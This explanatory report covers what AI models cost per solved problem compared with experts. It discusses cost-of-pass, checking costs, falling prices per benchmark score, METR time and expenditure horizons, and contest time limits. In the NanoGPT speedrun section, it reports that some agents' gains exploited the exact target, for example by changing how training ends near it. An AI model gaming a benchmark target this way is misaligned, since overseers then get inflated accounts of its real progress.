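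If Yue and colleagues' finding holds for the largest models, training on long solutions gives a lasting but limited gain. In the invented example, the base model needs about 18 attempts to match the trained model's 60% chance on a problem. A user with a reliable checker could get the same result by running the base model on a machine with 18 times the throughput. Training helps a user without a checker more, because most of the 18 answers would be wrong and the user couldn't reliably identify the right one.

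If reinforcement learning can also expand the range of problems a model can solve, the gains from longer thinking can accumulate. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A training step with 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of producing a success to learn from. If longer thinking raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%, and training can then make the solution routine. AlphaZero's search similarly finds better moves for the network to learn from, which may be why it could go from random to perfect play. Repeating this process over many rounds would turn speed into quality, an example of what Bostrom calls indirect reach.

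Epoch AI believes that reinforcement learning has already made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. Its examples include many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how long a job AI systems can complete. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the training achieved this largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, a model would keep the ability but would still have to generate the extra tokens each time it used it.

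## Dollar cost per solved problem, for models and for experts

A model that gets one problem in five right leaves its user paying for four failures with every success. The cost per solved problem includes those failures:

cost per solved problem = cost per attempt / success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a user who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average. The expected cost of a solution is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as "cost-of-pass". The 200,000-token chain in the first section's example cost $4, so if 20% of such attempts succeed, a solution costs $4 / 0.2 = $20 on average.

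### What checking adds

The $20 assumes that the user can recognise a right answer at no cost. This is nearly true when a program can check the answer. Otherwise somebody has to read every answer, including the wrong ones:

cost per solved problem = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose an expert who charges $150 an hour needs half an hour to check each of the model's answers. Each attempt then costs $4 + $75 = $79, and a solution costs $79 / 0.2 = $395. If the expert instead solves the problem directly, taking five hours and succeeding 90% of the time, a solution costs $750 / 0.9 = $833, or $917 if a colleague checks each answer for another $75.

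| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Per solution, free checking | Per solution, $75 per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | $4 | 20% | $20 | $395 |
| Model, ten times the thinking | $40 | 30% | $133 | $383 |
| Expert | $750 | 90% | $833 | $917 |

In the second row, the model uses ten times as many tokens, which is assumed to raise its success rate by 10 percentage points. If checking is free, the extra thinking is poor value, because the user could make ten shorter attempts for the same money. If each check costs $75, the longer attempt costs slightly less per solution, because the expert reads fewer wrong answers. Longer thinking is therefore worth more when answers are expensive to check.

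Paying for checking also raises the success rate a model needs to match the expert's $833 per solved problem. A model that costs $4 per attempt breaks even at a success rate of about 0.5% if checking is free, and 9.5% if checking each attempt costs $75.

Like the formula for repeated attempts, this one applies to one problem at a time. In the earlier mix, the model has a 19% success rate on half the problems and 1% on the other half. At $4 per attempt, a solution costs about $21 on the easier half and $400 on the harder half, so a user who wants all the problems solved pays an average of about $210 per problem. Dividing $4 by the average success rate of 10% would give only $40. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, the cost is infinite.

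In practice, a user would eventually give up on the model and call the expert. If the model makes one checked attempt first, the expected cost is $79 + 0.8 × $833, or about $746, compared with $833 for going straight to the expert. This assumes the expert does as well as usual on the problems the model fails.

### Costs by type of task

Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025 with experts on six tests. They estimated an expert's time and pay from sources such as the tests' makers, contest rules and tutoring rates. The AIME, for example, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. They assumed a qualified expert is almost always right, and their formula includes no cost for checking.

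The table gives the results for four of the models. For each problem, the calculation uses the cheaper of the model and the expert, and the figures are averages over the problems in each test.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B (small) | GPT-4o (large) | o1 (reasoning) | o3-mini (small reasoning) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding two-digit numbers | $0.00005 | $0.0023 | $0.019 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | $0.19 | $0.17 | $0.22 | $0.11 |
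| BBQ (reliance on stereotypes) | $0.027 | $0.0062 | $0.043 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $18.58 | $14.07 | $8.07 | $8.18 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | $3.38 | $0.96 | $0.90 | $0.76 |
| AIME 2024 | $15.33 | $14.01 | $2.85 | $2.03 |

All the models are good at adding two-digit numbers, so the cheapest one is the best choice, and o1 costs about 400 times as much as Llama for the same result. On the AIME the order is reversed, and o1 costs less than Llama. The user has to call the expert for every problem that the model can't solve for less than the expert charges, so a high figure mainly means that the expert still solves many of the problems. Adding reasoning models to the available options cut the cost of the cheapest combination of models and experts by 81% on the AIME and 74% on MATH-500.

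Erol and colleagues conclude that large models without reasoning training are the most economical for tests of knowledge. Their figures support this for BBQ but not for GPQA Diamond, where o1 and o3-mini were the cheapest of the ten models.

They also tested whether some common techniques save money on models without reasoning training. Majority voting with three or four votes saved nothing on any of the six tests. Three votes cost three times as much as one attempt, so they would have to triple the success rate to break even, which is impossible for a model that is already right more than a third of the time. A user who can recognise a correct answer for free does better to check each attempt and stop at the first success. Voting makes more sense when checking is expensive, but the formula leaves out the cost of checking. Another method, TALE-EP, has the model estimate how many tokens a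 question needs and then answer within that budget. It cut costs by 67% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA Diamond, but by only 0.2% on MATH-500.

A model's price per token is a poor guide to any of these costs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight newer reasoning models on nine tasks and compared them in pairs. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash's list price is 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total cost over all the tasks was 22% higher. These reversals happened mainly because some models generate far more thinking tokens than others.

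### Easy puzzles and open problems

A model can cost far more than a person on a task that people find easy. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few small coloured grids and applies it to a new one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at high effort in late 2024. That is the cost per attempt, so the cost per solved puzzle is at least as high. At $150 an hour, $3,000 would pay for 20 hours of an expert's time, while a person typically solves one of these puzzles in minutes.

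Other problems have no human price for comparison. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has a website of problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős. In August 2026 he selected 68 of the 652 unsolved ones for Epoch AI, choosing those that looked hardest and most interesting. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, which ends when the model finds a proof or disproof, spends $300 or works for 72 hours. It can run programs, delegate work to subagents and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

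*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems (3%). If every attempt had used its full budget, the run would have cost $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. The actual cost may be lower, because an attempt can end before spending its full budget. The cost per solution is also imprecise, because the same total would have come to $6,800 each with three solutions and $20,400 with only one.

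The $10,200 is the price of solving some problem on the list. A user can't rely on it as the price of solving a particular problem, because the model attempted each one only once. The model may have had a 3% chance on every problem, or it may have been certain to solve two and unable to solve the other 66. In the second case, another $10,200 would buy 34 failed attempts at one of the 66.

Checking costs little here, because the models write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. But Epoch AI warns that writing a formal proof is an extra burden for the models, and people still have to make sure that the Lean version of a problem matches the original. Bloom reviewed every statement that Epoch AI had produced automatically.

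Calculating a human price requires knowing how many hours mathematicians spend on such a problem and how often they succeed. Nobody had solved any of these problems by August 2026, and nobody records the hours spent on failed attempts. The expert in Erol and colleagues' comparison is almost always right, but no such expert exists for an open problem. At $150 an hour, $10,200 pays for 68 hours, so a mathematician would be cheaper only if a solution took fewer than 68 hours on average, including failed attempts.

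By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had since solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. These solutions show that the problems could be solved, but not what solving them cost, because that depends on how much work went into both the solutions and the failed attempts.

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to solve a different set of ten problems would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is $200 per problem, about a fiftieth of the figure from the Erdős run. But it is unclear from the statement whether the total includes failed attempts at these or other problems. It also excludes the later work people did with the model to turn the solutions into manuscripts. The Erdős figure is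 a better guide to what a user would pay, because the problems were fixed in advance and the cost includes the 66 failures.

### The falling price of a given score

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mainly because the studies measure different things. In an early estimate, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a fixed benchmark score. A later Epoch AI report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), also counts how many tokens the models use. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the price per token of models of equal capability across the whole market.

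| Study | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from a model with a fixed score | Three years | 9–900 |
| Roodman | Reaching a fixed score with the cheapest model | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10 |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer, from a model or an expert | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3 (AIME), 25 (MATH-500) |
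| Zhu | Tokens from a model of fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

Erol and colleagues fitted a curve in which cost falls towards a constant floor. On that curve, only the part of the cost above the floor halves at a steady rate, every 7.1 months for the AIME and every 2.6 months for MATH-500.

Roodman's report covers GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests, chess puzzles and another set of game puzzles. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the method finds the cheapest model that reaches each score at each date, then multiplies the number of tokens that model used by their price. The price of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) remains after four quarters, a 13-fold fall. Prices fell faster on mathematics (50–52% a quarter) than on games (39–43%).

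The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. When a model first reaches a score, the price drops by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The reason may be that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up, though the report doesn't test this.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did as well less than 18 months later for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. The score is set so that guessing earns zero, so 75% corresponds to 81.25% correct answers.

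In this example, Roodman and Bye date OpenAI's release of o3 to 31 January 2025, but the model released that day was o3-mini, and o3 followed on 16 April. The fall is about 80-fold a year if spread over 18 months, and more than 150-fold a year if counted from April. Both rates are far above the average of 13-fold, so the example is not typical.

It does show how much less thinking a newer model can need. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that Luna's output price fell to $1.20 per million tokens on 30 July 2026. Even at that price, $0.0004 buys only about 330 output tokens, so Luna must have reached the score with very little thinking.

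If Roodman and Bye used the reduced price, the 80% cut alone accounts for a factor of five. OpenAI attributes the cut to more efficient infrastructure, but the savings it mentions, 20% lower deployment costs and token generation more than 15% faster, are too small to explain it. Competition from cheaper models probably played a part, as The Decoder suggests.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate such effects. They used the lowest price any provider charged for each model, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but the 13 data points are also consistent with no fall.

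To isolate technical progress, they then looked only at open models, which leave little room for high profit margins because any company can run them. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better models and software. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This fits Roodman's finding that newly reached levels get cheaper fastest.

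Zhu's rate is much lower because Zhu estimates how list prices relate to capability across the models on sale, while Roodman follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu finds that the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more for a similar price, as existing models hardly got cheaper. The estimate is sensitive to which benchmarks are used to measure capability. Leaving out six that may have leaked into training data made the fall much smaller under two of the three statistical methods.

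After adjusting for quality, Zhu finds no reliable evidence that the price per completed task has fallen. But the token counts behind this result come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so Zhu acknowledges that they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

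Few users would save as much as that estimate implies. Most don't switch models whenever a cheaper one appears, and developers may train their models to do well on benchmarks. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of checking answers. In the example with the $4 attempt, a 13-fold price drop cuts the cost of an attempt to 31 cents and the cost of a solution from $20 to $1.54. If an expert still spends half an hour checking every answer, the cost of a solution falls only from $395 to $377.

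### Why the best results get dearer

The cost of getting the best available score rises, even though the cost of a given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best model of the day on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. These figures are rough because only five to seven models per benchmark held the top score.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a record rises, because the record score keeps going up. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper in a year, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points to a model's accuracy. Gaining 20 points through longer thinking alone takes 100 times as many tokens, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Matching the old record now costs a tenth of what it did.

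Better training can also raise the best score on a test without making each answer more expensive, though how much it contributes differs between tests. On GPQA Diamond, models improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, so roughly half of the progress came with higher spending. Spending made much less difference on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on these two tests, since it doesn't directly raise the cost of an answer.

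Prices in July 2026 show that a small gain among the top-scoring models can cost more than a larger gain below it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports scores and costs from an index by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 55 points at $0.55 a task, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points at $1.04, and Claude Fable 5 60 points at $2.75. Moving from Terra to Sol added four points for another $0.49 a task, while moving from Sol to Fable 5 added one point for another $1.71. Part of that last difference may reflect what the two companies choose to charge. All three figures are costs per attempt, whether or not the model succeeded.

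## How the cost comparison changes as tasks get longer

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

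David Rein of METR, the organisation behind the measure, estimated on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and perhaps every four since 2024. The horizon has since become harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

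A model's time horizon doesn't include the cost of its attempts. Suppose the horizon doubles from two hours to four while the cost of an attempt quadruples from $20 to $80. The model then costs $20 per hour of human work instead of $10. If both trends continued to a horizon of 32 hours, the model would cost $160 per hour, and tasks that long or longer would cost more than hiring an expert at $150 an hour.

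### Whether the hourly cost is rising

Toby Ord argues that this may be happening. He divides the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the same task, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. His figures come from a 2025 METR chart that plots spending against the length of task each model could complete. On that chart, a human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour.

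At its cheapest point, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Near the limit of their abilities, those costs rose to $13 and $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is about $10 and $240 per task. The longer task therefore cost about 25 times as much, though it was less than three times as long. At o3's full horizon of an hour and a half, an attempt would cost $525, while a person would do the same work for $180. Since half of such attempts fail, each solved task would cost about $1,050.

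Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest points. The correlation is weak and based on only a few models. Ord suspects that the price estimates for OpenAI's models were too high, because METR seems to have based them on o1's prices.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reached the opposite result in a 2026 post. It found that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, or $4.50 per hour of human work at $150 an hour, and that this share has not risen over time. Rein's account of METR's tests as of September 2025 is consistent with this. METR let its agents use about 8 million tokens per task, which on the longer tasks cost at most about a tenth of an expert's pay. Rein still expected very long tasks to become expensive, because models were learning to make good use of more computation.

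The two sides also differ over what counts as a rise in cost. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says a model may use more tokens because it is doing a larger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or because it is spending more relative to what the person would charge. He calls only the second inference scaling. If a model's horizon grows from one hour to eight while the cost of an attempt grows from $5 to $40, the model still costs $5 per hour of human work, and its horizon could grow the same way again without raising that rate. But if a gain comes from raising the model's cost from 3% to 60% of a person's, a second twentyfold increase would make the model 12 times as expensive as the person.

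Greenblatt illustrated this with invented curves, and he only suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first, harmless kind. Ord replied that METR's real curves start out even better than Greenblatt assumed. On some of them, task length grows roughly as the fifth power of spending. But the curves of OpenAI's models cross, so a newer model is cheaper at some task lengths but not others. Ord added that the hourly cost can rise even when a new model beats the old one at every budget.

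Greenblatt then objected to the chart itself. METR produced the low-budget points by cutting long runs short, and an agent working with a large budget may leave its answer until the end. Its results at $5 would then look worse than those of an agent told that it had only $5 to spend. Ord accepted this objection, which casts more doubt on his figures for small budgets than on those for large ones.

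All the models in Ord's analysis were among the best available when they appeared, so his figures leave out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. Epoch AI imagines that the first model able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline Epoch AI considers, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI says the decline might slow because very small models may never become capable agents, and models distilled from larger ones seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

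Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since the cost of record results can rise while the cost of any given result falls. Ord's conclusion allows for this, since he expects practical use to lag behind the time-horizon trend. However, Ord and Redwood make conflicting factual claims about whether the best new models are getting more expensive relative to people on the hardest tasks the models can do.

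### The data that would decide it

METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, defines a number that would settle the disagreement if somebody tracked it over several generations of models:

human-relative cost = a person's cost to reach a score / the agent's cost to reach it

A higher value means a cheaper agent, despite the measure's name. Redwood's 3% corresponds to a value of about 33. If Redwood is right, each new model should score about 33 on tasks at its own horizon, while Ord's argument implies that the value falls towards 1. To measure the value properly, researchers would have to give agents several budgets and tell them each budget in advance. They would also have to count failed attempts and use the prices users actually pay, including discounts for text the model has already processed.

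The human times used in the ratio are uncertain too. METR usually pays several people to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would lower Ord's hourly costs by 22–32%. Errors of that size matter little for a model that costs 3% of a person's wage, but they could determine whether GPT-5, at $120 an hour, is cheaper than a person.

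Multiplying task length by ten may also add more difficulty for long tasks than for short ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A cost trend fitted to short tasks would predict the cost of long ones poorly.

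### Retrying tasks beyond the horizon

A user can also give a model tasks longer than its horizon and pay for repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, whatever the length of the task, and checking is free. If every hour of work carries the same risk of failure, each additional horizon length halves the chance of success. Ord thinks a slower decline is more likely, in which the success rate is 0.5 raised to the power of (length / horizon)^0.6. The table shows the cost per solved task as a share of the person's cost.

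| Task length | Success, constant risk | Cost | Success, gentler decline | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 × horizon | 50% | 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 × horizon | 25% | 12% | 35% | 9% |
| 4 × horizon | 6% | 48% | 20% | 15% |
| 8 × horizon | 0.4% | 768% | 9% | 34% |

If the risk is constant, the model becomes more expensive than the person when tasks reach about five times its horizon. Cutting token prices tenfold would move that point only to about eight times the horizon, so lengthening the horizon would do far more to keep the model cheaper on long tasks. With the gentler decline, the model remains cheaper at every task length in the table.

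Both calculations assume that another attempt has the same chance of succeeding as the last, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near its time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So retrying would help with only about a third of these tasks.

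### The budget at which people catch up

The time horizon treats each task as passed or failed and doesn't fix how much either side may spend. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which agent's score(x) ≥ person's score(x)

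Here x is the amount each spends. Suppose a person speeds up a program by 1% for every $2,500, while an agent speeds it up by 1% for the first $1,000 and adds nothing after that. The agent is ahead at $1,000, but the person catches up at $2,500, which is the expenditure horizon.

The definition assumes that agents do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. METR had seen this pattern in RE-Bench, its 2024 set of research-engineering tasks that take machine-learning engineers about eight hours. One task is to repair a partly scrambled neural network. According to METR, the 2025 test PaperBench showed the same pattern.

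METR tried the new measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 142 hours and together sped up training by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every improvement, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The result was about 16 hours per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

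Six models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. A run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including tokens and computer time for experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speed-ups of about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's rate, people would gain a 4% speed-up for $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Much of the agents' work was making small adjustments to settings, and some of it exploited the exact target, for example by changing how training ends once the model being trained is very close to it. But the maintainer praised GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading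 code, which GPT-5.5 worked out by studying its own timing logs.

### How much the estimates could move

METR cautions that its set-up was inefficient. Each agent had continuous access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The human estimate excludes computing costs, but the two contributors spent only a few hundred dollars on computing per improvement. Cheaper experiments would not change the result much, because people would produce Opus 4.8's final 1.5% for about $3,750. Even if the agent were free, its horizon could rise from $3,300 to at most $3,750 unless it found more improvements.

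The human cost matters more. METR recalculated the horizons under two other assumptions.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the two models change places in the first row. In the last row, Opus 4.8's horizon is longer than its run, so the agent was still ahead of people when it stopped.

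METR thinks its estimate of the human cost is probably too low, because it leaves out earlier research and time spent thinking between projects. One contributor put that time at about 500 hours over a year. Spread over his 18 records, this is about 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours that the six improvements took on average. If the true human cost is twice METR's figure, agents are more competitive than the headline result suggests.

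Two other features of the test may have shortened the horizons. The starting record already included some work by AI systems, which left fewer easy gains, and the test covers only agents working alone. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on this contest. If they do, that training could have lengthened the horizons.

### Why agents lead at first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks more apples per dollar than a person but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements, and the share that remains unpicked is

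remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the lower branches, where people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the upper branches, where only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000).

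| Budget | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is about $3,400. Another $3,400 would yield only 1% more of the apples if spent on the agent, but 20% more if spent on the person. This is why an agent that matches a week of human work can't match two weeks by running twice.

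The best plan is to pay the agent until another dollar would bring the same return from the person as from the agent, and then pay only the person. In this example, the buyer switches at about $1,350, well before the two curves cross. With $10,000, a buyer gets 67% of the apples this way, compared with 63% from the person alone.

The model also explains how agents can improve on the best human work without being able to replace people. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to his training code over two days. It kept about 20, for a combined improvement of about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes, which correspond to apples left on the lower branches in the model, but he did not consider them ground-breaking research.

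The fixed limit on the agent's reach is a simplification. In the NanoGPT test, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling brought a roughly equal gain. Even without a fixed limit, an agent with these diminishing returns eventually falls behind a person whose gains stay proportional to spending.

### Whether the curves still cross

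A new generation of models can do harder work, which raises λ. If λ rises from 30% to 90% in the example, the crossing point moves from $3,400 to about $23,000. If λ reaches 100%, the agent is ahead at every budget and has no expenditure horizon. METR's human-relative cost would still work in that case, because it compares the cost of getting the same result from an agent and from a human. In July 2026 METR still thought the crossing pattern described current agents well, but expected it to stop holding at some point.

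Newer figures from OpenAI show that agents are improving quickly but still do worse on longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of tasks of that length that agents at OpenAI completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have changed over those months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than on METR's tidier tasks, and that the gap is growing.

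Spending has risen too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a tenth of researchers used about $23,000 or more. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) calculates these amounts at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so the company's own costs are probably lower. At $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for two days of another researcher's work, and $23,000 would pay for about 19 days.

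OpenAI's staff seem to find this worthwhile. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. But OpenAI's figures don't include the hours of human work the agents replaced, which are needed to calculate a cost per solved task or a crossing point.

METR's later study of Anthropic found a much larger effect than the NanoGPT test did. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in October 2026 that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's researchers work with their agents, while the NanoGPT agents worked alone. People who direct an agent can give it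 the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves, so agents can speed up a laboratory long before they beat its researchers at large budgets.

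## Time limits: olympiads, programming contests and open problems

A model that costs less than an expert isn't necessarily faster. Contests are useful for comparing speeds because people and machines can work on the same problems under the same time limit. The problems are also new. In 2024 Google DeepMind stopped training its olympiad system before the organisers released that year's problems, so it can't have trained on the answers. Grading is strict too. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a program earns points only if it is fully correct. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), graders award up to seven points for each written proof.

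Organisers choose problems that at least some students can solve within hours, so contests reveal less about problems that would take an expert months.

### Expected time per solved problem

Failed attempts take time as well as money. If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a user who makes one attempt after another waits on average

expected time per solved problem = t / p

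Attempts that take an hour and succeed 10% of the time therefore need ten hours per solution. A user can shorten the wait by running k attempts at once and starting another batch only if all of them fail:

expected time per solved problem = t / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this to one-hour attempts that cost $4 each, with p = 0.1.

| Attempts at once | Chance that a batch succeeds | Expected time | Expected cost |
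|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10 hours | $40 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 hours | $49 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 hours | $61 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 1 hour | $201 |

The cost rises because the user pays for the whole batch even when several attempts succeed. The time can't fall below one hour, no matter how many attempts run in parallel.

These times assume instant checking. If a person needs ten minutes to check an answer and stops at the first correct one, they check ten answers on average, which takes 100 minutes whatever the batch size. This brings the total wait to 11 hours 40 minutes for single attempts and 2 hours 40 minutes for batches of 50.

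Under a time limit, running attempts in parallel raises the chance of success instead of shortening the wait. A 4.5-hour session fits four of these attempts in a row, which gives a 34% chance of solving the problem. Running ten at a time fits 40 attempts and raises the chance to 98.5%. Someone who knows only that the model solved the problem within the session can't tell whether it ran attempts one at a time or ten at a time.

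### The mathematical olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students attempt six problems in two sessions of 4.5 hours, for a maximum of 42 points. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry scored 28, one point below a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded its proofs by the contest's rules. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, far longer than the students had.

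AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised geometry program, produced the quick solution in 19 seconds once it had the problem in formal language. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, produced the slow ones. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model suggested 500 candidates, and AlphaProof tried for up to ten minutes to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates on one problem but only 7% on another.

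AlphaProof then trained itself on the problem it had to solve. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on these by reinforcement learning until it could prove the original. This took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved. One of them was the hardest in the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

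Hubert and colleagues give compute budgets for a set of 258 past IMO problems, measured in days of running one TPU, Google's AI chip.

| Average compute per problem | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---:|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | Practice on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | Practice on variants | 58.3% |

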